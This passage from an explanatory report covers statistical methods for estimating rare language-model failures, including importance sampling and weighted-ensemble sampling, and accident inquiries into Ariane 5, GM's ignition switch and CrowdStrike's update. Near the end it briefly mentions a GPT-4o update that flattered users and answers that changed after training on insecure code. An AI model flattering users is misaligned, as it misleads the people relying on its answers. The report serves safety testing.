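Long outputs make these weights unstable, because the ratio for the whole text is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If the original is only 10% more likely than the copy to produce each of 50 tokens, the text's weight is 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117.

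The researchers tested 319 events on two small models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2. They chose mostly simple events, such as a particular word appearing in a story, because they could calculate the true rates accurately. For 50-token outputs from GPT-2 and events with rates between one in 10 million and one in 100 million, the method needed about 1,100 samples for 95% of its estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the true rate, while direct sampling needed about 92 million. Including the compute used to train the copy, the method still took about 950 times less compute than direct sampling.

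The method saved less computation on complicated events. For a three-word sequence with a probability of about one in 800,000, direct sampling took 35 times as much computation as the method. For a sequence that occurred in 0.26% of outputs, the method took about 59 times as much computation as direct sampling because it required training the copy. A tester therefore has little reason to use the method on failures that a few thousand ordinary samples would reveal.

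In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample from the original model instead of a separate proposal. They start many answers and pause at intervals to sort the unfinished ones into groups. They copy answers in groups with few members and drop some from crowded groups, while keeping each group's total weight unchanged. If they split an unfinished answer carrying 10% of the weight into four copies, each copy carries 2.5%. This samples rare kinds of answers more heavily, and the estimate stays right on average however the researchers choose the groups.

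One version's estimates of how often a model with 33 million parameters writes a toxic story averaged 1.29 in 100,000, close to the reference rate of 1.24 in 100,000. The agreement is partly luck, because the reference rate is based on about 13 toxic stories in a million and estimates from single runs varied by more than the rate itself. Compared with direct sampling, the best version was about twice as efficient, while a version that grouped answers only by their toxicity score was less efficient.

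The most useful result for safety testers came from changing the definition of failure after sampling. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity score that counted as a failure and reused the old samples. This change raised the true rate from 4.4 to 28.9 per 100,000. Two methods that used a proposal distribution had estimated the original rate to within 8%, but their new estimates were 58% and 61% too low because the methods had rarely sampled the milder toxic stories. The weighted-ensemble estimates were between 28.5 and 33.0 per 100,000.

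A developer would face the same problem if it added a topic to its policy and reused its old importance samples. Those samples would cover failures under the old policy and might contain almost none of the new kind.

### Results on small and large models

| Work | What varies | Largest models tested | Failures tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton | Inputs | Four layers | One in 100,000 to one in a billion |
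| Parulekar and Liu | Inputs, through internal activity | Four layers | One in 100,000 to one in a billion |
| Jones and colleagues | Inputs | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Worst of up to 90,000 queries |
| Yang and colleagues | Outputs | Gemma-2, 2.6 billion parameters | As rare as one in a billion |
| Liu and colleagues | Outputs | Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B | 0.25% to 3.8% in three categories on Llama |

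Only Jones and colleagues studied how a commercial model's failures vary across inputs. They checked their forecasts up to about 1,000 times the number of queries they had tested. They expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but nobody has confirmed this.

The estimates near one in a billion all come from small models and simple events. Liu and colleagues' method missed the reference rates on Llama by 14% to 26%, while the two older methods missed by 31% to 129%. But those failures were common enough to measure directly with 10,000 samples. The prompts were also openly harmful requests, so the results don't cover inputs presumed safe.

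Importance sampling is hard to apply to real conversations mainly because the weights depend on how likely a user is to send a particular message, which nobody can calculate. Wu and Hilton suggest having a second language model generate the inputs, because it assigns a probability to every text it writes. A tester could then calculate the weights, but the result would estimate the failure rate on that model's text, which may differ from what users write.

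A developer with access to its own traffic can avoid the problem by weighting groups instead of single messages. In the server example, the tester needs only the share of tasks that are server clean-ups. A million logged tasks would contain about 100 of them, enough to estimate the share to within about 10%, and nobody would have to grade the results. But errors in sorting the logs carry over directly to the estimate. If the classifier misses half the server tasks, and those it finds are typical of the rest, the estimated number of failures will be half what it should be.

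This is also a good way to use the results of a search for failures. If a user complaint or an automated search reveals the problem with renaming photographs, the developer can count such requests in its logs and add them to the mixture, with 2,500 draws from each risky group and 5,000 from ordinary traffic. Each risky group should then produce about 25 failures, and the estimate rises to the correct two in a million with the same 14% standard error. The bound of 600 in a million still applies to failures nobody has found yet.

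## Engineering failures in parts assumed safe

Importance sampling gives only a loose bound on failures that nobody suspects, and engineers who test machines have the same difficulty. They can't test every part under every condition, so they decide in advance which parts are probably safe. When one of these decisions goes badly wrong, an official inquiry often records what the engineers assumed, why, and which test would have shown the mistake. Detailed records of this kind exist for a rocket that broke up in 1996, a car ignition switch linked to at least 15 deaths, and a software update that crashed about 8.5 million computers in 2024.

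### How engineers rank hazards

Reliability engineers often use a method called failure mode and effects analysis. They list the ways each part can fail and score each failure from 1 to 10 for how bad its effect would be (S), how often it is likely to occur (O) and how likely the existing checks are to miss it (D). Multiplying the scores gives a risk priority number:

RPN = S × O × D

The engineers then work down the list from the highest number, redesigning and testing. Failures below a cut-off may get no further attention.

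Suppose the cut-off is 100. A failure that scores 9 for severity, 5 for occurrence and 5 for detection has a risk number of 225, so the engineers test for it. If they wrongly score its severity as 3, the number falls to 75 and they don't test for it. They also don't test for it if they get the severity right but wrongly score its occurrence as 2, because the number is then 90.

A label that marks a fault as mild lowers the severity score, and a good record lowers the occurrence score. It can also lower the detection score, because people come to trust checks that have never let a serious fault through. Once a failure is below the cut-off, nobody tests for it, so no new data can correct the score. Neyman's formula has the same problem when a tester enters a failure rate of zero.

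Many engineers therefore review every failure with a very high severity score, however unlikely it seems. This protects against misjudging a failure's likelihood, but not its severity.

The inquiries into the three accidents don't report scores like these, but they do show which judgments were wrong.

### Ariane 5 flight 501

Ariane 5, a European rocket, broke up on its first flight on 4 June 1996, about 39 seconds after the main engine's ignition sequence began. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996) reports the findings of the official inquiry board, which Lions chaired.

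The board traced the accident to the inertial reference system, a unit that measures which way the rocket is pointing and how it is moving. The main computer used these measurements to steer the engine nozzles. Ariane 5 carried two identical units, one active and one on standby. Their software was almost the same as on Ariane 4, where it had worked well.

Part of the software aligned the unit before launch. On Ariane 4, it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that the launch team could restart the countdown quickly after a late hold. The team had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch preparation and didn't need this feature, but the engineers kept it, presumably because they didn't want to change software that worked.

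The alignment code converted a value related to the rocket's horizontal speed from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767, so a larger value would cause an error. The engineers had found seven variables at risk of such errors but protected only four, to keep the computer's workload below 80% of capacity. They left the other three unprotected because they believed each was either physically limited or had a large margin of safety.

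That was true of the speed-related value on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast. If the value grew in proportion to speed, a peak at a quarter of the limit on Ariane 4 would have looked very safe, but the same value would have exceeded the limit by 25% on Ariane 5. The board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check the unprotected variables. The project's partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification.

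Two tests could have revealed the error. In one, the supplier would have fed the unit simulated signals for Ariane 5's planned flight while a turntable imitated the rocket's rotation. The supplier didn't run this test, mainly because the unit's specification left out the trajectory.

The project team also simulated many complete flights, but it used software imitations of the reference units instead of the real ones. It had planned to include the real units but decided against it in 1992, partly because it considered them already fully qualified and partly for technical reasons, such as the difficulty of producing accurate enough test signals. Lions's board accepted that these reasons were technically valid but concluded that the team should have given up some accuracy to test the real units.

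The supplier had thoroughly tested the unit in physical conditions harsher than Ariane 5 was expected to meet, but nobody had tested how it would handle the rocket's normal flight.

About 37 seconds after ignition began, the value in the standby unit went over the limit and the unit shut down. The active unit did the same about a twentieth of a second later, then sent diagnostic data that the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the nozzles to correct an error that didn't exist, and the rocket turned so sharply that it broke up. The alignment code would have stopped running about ten seconds later.

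The standby unit didn't help because the designers had planned for random hardware faults. If each unit breaks at random on one flight in 1,000, both will break on only one flight in a million. But two units with the same software will make the same error on the same flight. A safety tester who uses a second copy of a model to check the first copy's answers has a similar problem, because the second copy may miss the errors the first one makes.

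According to ESA's *Measures taken after 1st Ariane-5 test flight* (1996), the European and French space agencies strengthened the launcher's flight qualification review and ordered specialised audits six days after the accident. Lions's board later made 14 recommendations, including switching off the alignment code at lift-off, putting trajectory data in every specification and test, and running complete flight simulations with as much real equipment as possible. The board also told the engineers to identify every assumption in the flight software about the values it would receive.

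The board also recommended that the project reconsider which components it called critical, taking software failures into account. It had found that engineers treated software as correct until someone showed a fault, and it recommended assuming that software is faulty until someone shows it is correct.

### General Motors' ignition switch

Engineers at General Motors (GM) knew for years about a fault in the ignition switch of several small cars, including the Saturn Ion and the Chevrolet Cobalt, but thought it was minor. A spring and plunger in the switch were supposed to hold the key in the "Run" position. GM's specification required a turning force of at least 15 newton-centimetres to move the key out of that position, roughly what a 150-gram weight exerts at the end of a 10-centimetre lever.

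GM admitted much of what happened in a statement of facts attached to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York's *Verified Complaint* (2015). The supplier's tests in 2001 and early 2002 found the problem, showing that early versions of the ignition switch turned too easily. The engineer in charge approved it anyway because he didn't want to delay production or risk the switch's electrical performance.

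Later investigators did not have the test result. GM slides published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2014) show that the company closed an October 2004 report about the switch without acting on it, using a code that meant "part met requirements".

Drivers of GM's Cobalt could turn off the engine by bumping the key with a knee, losing power steering and power brakes while the car was moving. Two GM safety executives test-drove a Cobalt in June 2005 and confirmed that this happened easily. Electronic Design's *Report details engineering's role in GM Cobalt switch defect* mentions a quality manager who had such a stall himself and still saw it as a matter of convenience.

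GM later hired Anton Valukas, a lawyer, to find out why the recall had taken so long. According to his report, as quoted by GM Authority (2014), staff regarded the fault as a "customer convenience" issue, annoying but not particularly serious. MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) adds that they wrongly believed drivers could still steer after the power steering failed.

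This label affected what GM did next. In *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas*, Valukas (2014) told the Senate that engineers debated whether repairs were cost-effective because they didn't realize they were dealing with a safety defect. They closed their first inquiry in March 2005 after deciding that no repair offered "an acceptable business case". They also rejected a change to the key that would have cost less than a dollar per car.

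That summer, GM's product investigators took the problem to the first stage of the company's recall process. The managers there decided it wasn't a safety concern. Instead of a recall, GM sent dealers a bulletin offering key inserts to customers who complained. Only about 430 customers received an insert.

The managers had considered the stall, but not that the module controlling the airbags also shut down when the key left "Run". Some GM employees had understood this connection by 2001, but the people investigating the Cobalt in 2004 and 2005 had not. To score the severity properly, someone would have had to trace every system connected to the switch.

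The Ion's airbag module couldn't record data after losing power, so it left no evidence of the key's position in crashes where the ignition switch had disabled it. The Cobalt's module did record the position. In July 2005, a 16-year-old driver died in a Cobalt whose airbags failed to deploy, and the module's data showed that the key had been in "Accessory".

In 2007, a police officer and researchers at Indiana University both linked another fatal Cobalt crash to the key's position. GM took much longer to explain the pattern, partly because the engineer who had approved the switch authorised a stronger version in 2006 without changing the part number. Investigators therefore couldn't understand why newer cars had fewer problems. According to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2016), an investigator for a dead driver's family found the explanation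 by taking two switches apart and comparing them.

GM recalled about 700,000 cars in February 2014 and had expanded the recall to more than 2 million by March. It has acknowledged 15 deaths in crashes where the ignition switch may have stopped the front airbags from deploying. But IndustryWeek's *GM Reaches Settlement After Criminal Ignition Probe* (2015) reports 124 confirmed deaths.

The mild label explains only part of the delay. By spring 2012, some GM staff knew that the switch could disable the airbags, but the company still took about 20 months to tell its regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). That was concealment rather than a mistaken presumption of safety. Even in 2005, a manager had kept the word "stall" out of the dealers' bulletin to avoid attracting NHTSA's attention. The decisions to close the early inquiries are therefore the best evidence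 of the label's effect.

The label also had some support at the time, because NHTSA agreed that stalls were not always safety defects. Still, people could object to it without knowing about the airbags. The manager responsible for the Cobalt's performance thought that losing power steering and brakes might be dangerous and wanted a repair regardless of cost, but his colleagues overruled him.

GM paid $35 million under NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2014) for failing to report the defect within five working days. It would also forfeit $900 million and accept an independent monitor to review its recalls, its public safety statements and how it shared engineering data, according to *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against General Motors*. WardsAuto's *GM Pledges to Fix Safety 'Failures,' But Questions Remain* reports that GM also stopped letting one person order changes to parts.

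### CrowdStrike's content update

CrowdStrike sells security software that monitors companies' computers for signs of an attack. Part of it, the Falcon sensor, runs in the Windows kernel (the core of the operating system), where an error can crash the whole computer.

CrowdStrike updated its sensor with new code and with content updates, files of settings that tell the sensor what activity to look for. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the company ran automated and manual tests on new code, then released it to its own computers, then to early adopters, and finally to everyone else. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Content updates went through fewer checks than new code.

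CrowdStrike sent out 10 to 12 content updates a day, each to all customers at once, according to *An Outage Strikes* (2025), the House Committee on Homeland Security's record of a hearing on the accident. Adam Meyers, a senior vice president at the company, testified that it had not treated the updates as code because they contained only configuration information. But the sensor read them inside the kernel, where a bad configuration file could do as much damage as bad code.

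CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to an input mismatch in a sensor the company released in February 2024. The sensor had a new feature that could detect a new kind of attack. The feature's definition listed 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values.

At first, the missing 21st value made no difference. Every content update for the feature had a wildcard in that field, which matches anything, so the sensor never had to look the value up. On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent an update that required a specific match there. The sensor tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20, went past the end of the list and crashed Windows.

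Several checks had missed the mismatch. The company had chosen 12 automated test cases to represent expected use, but all of them had a wildcard in the 21st field. It had also run a stress test with settings designed to match any possible value. These tests didn't reveal the problem because a field that accepts any value doesn't need to be read. A separate program, the validator, checked each update before release, but it was written on the assumption that the sensor would supply all 21 values.

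CrowdStrike didn't run each new update through the sensor's own interpreter before sending it to customers. It relied on the stress test, the validator and the success of four earlier updates for the same feature, one in March and three in April.

Four successes are very weak evidence. Even if CrowdStrike had chosen the four updates at random from all those it might send, their success would rule out only failure rates above about 53%, at 95% confidence. All four also had the wildcard, so they were alike in the one respect that mattered.

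The company had a much longer record with other content updates. Meyers (2024) told Congress in *Testimony of Adam Meyers* that it had used its validation and testing processes for a decade without such an incident. At 11 updates a day, that would be about 40,000 updates. By the rule of three, the failure rate would then be below about one in 13,000, which still allows a crash about every three years at that pace. The bound also applies only to updates like the earlier ones, and Meyers said that this kind of mismatch had never occurred before.

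CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then, about 8.5 million devices had crashed. The crashes grounded flights, led to cancelled operations and disrupted emergency call centres. At the hearing, a congressman cited an insurance company's estimate of $5.4 billion in losses.

The company corrected the number of inputs and added a check that stops the sensor from reading past the end of the list. It now tests every field with a non-wildcard value and tests every new update, not just the first one for each feature. It also releases content updates in stages, as it already did with code, and lets customers decide when to receive them.

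Staged release would probably have made the largest difference. An affected computer crashed soon after receiving the file, when Windows next sent the sensor a particular kind of notification. If CrowdStrike had sent the update to 1,000 computers first, it would almost certainly have seen the problem and stopped. Customers have less protection against new attacks while they wait, as Meyers pointed out to the House Committee on Homeland Security, but a delay of an hour would expose them much less than a delay of a month.

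CrowdStrike presumed the update was safe for both reasons. Because the update was labeled "content", CrowdStrike released it through a less cautious process than it used for code, and earlier successes persuaded the company that this particular update would work. Ariane's engineers relied mainly on a good record, while GM's engineers relied mainly on a mild label.

### What accident inquiries leave out

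These accidents can't show how often a presumption of safety is wrong, because inquiries begin only after a failure. Suppose engineers make 10,000 such assumptions, and three are wrong and each cause a major accident. Someone who reads the three inquiries will find a bad assumption in every one, although 99.97% of the assumptions were sound.

The inquiries mention some assumptions that held. Ariane's engineers left three variables unprotected, and only one had caused an error by the time the units shut down. Lions notes that reviews in a programme of that size deal successfully with thousands of problems. After its accident, CrowdStrike checked all the sensor's other features and found none with the wrong number of inputs.

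So the accidents are poor evidence that engineers should test everything, and a team that tried might have too little time left for the parts most likely to fail. A cheap test can still be worthwhile when failures are very rare. If CrowdStrike's decade of about 40,000 updates led to one accident costing $5.4 billion, the average loss was about $135,000 per update. Because this estimate rests on a single accident, its 95% interval is wide, from about $3,400 to $750,000. Even $3,400 would probably pay for loading a file onto a few test computers.

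That estimate is probably too high for security companies in general, since it includes CrowdStrike only because of its accident and leaves out companies that sent out as many updates without a crash. But the House Committee on Homeland Security heard that Symantec, another security company, had also crashed customers' computers with a faulty update in 2007 and had then begun to release its updates gradually.

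Hindsight also makes the missing test look more obvious than it was. An investigator knows which of the seven Ariane variables to examine, but the engineers had to consider the whole rocket. Lions acknowledges that errors of this type are hard to find in a review.

But the tests that would have prevented these accidents didn't depend on guessing the exact fault. Simulating Ariane 5's planned flight was an obvious test, and the project team had originally intended to include the real units. CrowdStrike could have tried a specific value in each field without suspecting the 21st. At GM, someone had called the fault a possible safety problem while the first inquiry was still open. The hindsight objection is much weaker against a recommendation to test the product as people will use it than against one to check a particular variable.

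Accident records also leave out harm that nobody traces to its cause. A rocket explosion gets an inquiry, but GM's switch was involved in fatal crashes for years before the company connected them, and a less serious defect might never have been noticed. Bad advice from a chatbot is even harder to trace, because the person who follows it may blame themselves or never learn that it was wrong. Counting only known accidents can therefore make presumptions of safety look more reliable than they are, at least for products whose failures are hard to notice.

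### How a model differs from a machine part

Engineers can often work out which parts a change will affect. Ariane 5 had a new trajectory, so its engineers could have listed every calculation that depended on speed and checked those first. A model's developer has no comparable list. Training on insecure code changed GPT-4o's answers to people who said they were bored, and nothing in the data would have led a tester to that question. The case for wide retesting is therefore stronger for models than for machines, since a developer can't safely assume that a change in one area hasn't affected others.

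A specification also makes it much easier to recognise a failure. GM's supplier could measure the switch's torque and compare it with the specified 15 newton-centimetres. Nobody has a similar figure for how much a chatbot should encourage someone who wants to quit a job. Failures on presumed-safe inputs are therefore harder to recognise in models, as OpenAI found with the flattering GPT-4o update.

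A single poor answer from a model also usually does less harm. One bad conversion destroyed a rocket, and one wrong field crashed every Windows computer that loaded the file, but a poor answer normally affects one conversation. If a fault appears in one answer out of 1,000, the developer may discover it while a new model still has few users, before the fault does much damage. That weakens the case for finding every ordinary fault before release, as long as the developer releases the model gradually and watches for the right problems. The argument doesn't apply to an agent that can delete files, because one mistake may be irreversible.

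Cost is the clearest reason to test models more widely than machines. Nobody could launch 3,000 rockets to see whether one failed, and even Ariane's ground tests needed special equipment. A developer can quickly run 3,000 ordinary prompts through a model. If each response and its automatic grading cost two cents, the test would cost $60, and 3 million prompts would cost $60,000. Ariane's engineers could reasonably say that they had to choose between tests, but a chatbot's developer can seldom give that reason for skipping a few thousand ordinary prompts or an old baseline set kept to catch regressions.

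Having people check the grades would cost far more, so a developer would probably have them read only a sample. Testing agents also costs more, because the tester has to build a safe copy of the files, servers and accounts the agent would use. The copy has to be accurate enough for the failure to happen, unlike the software that simulated Ariane's reference units.
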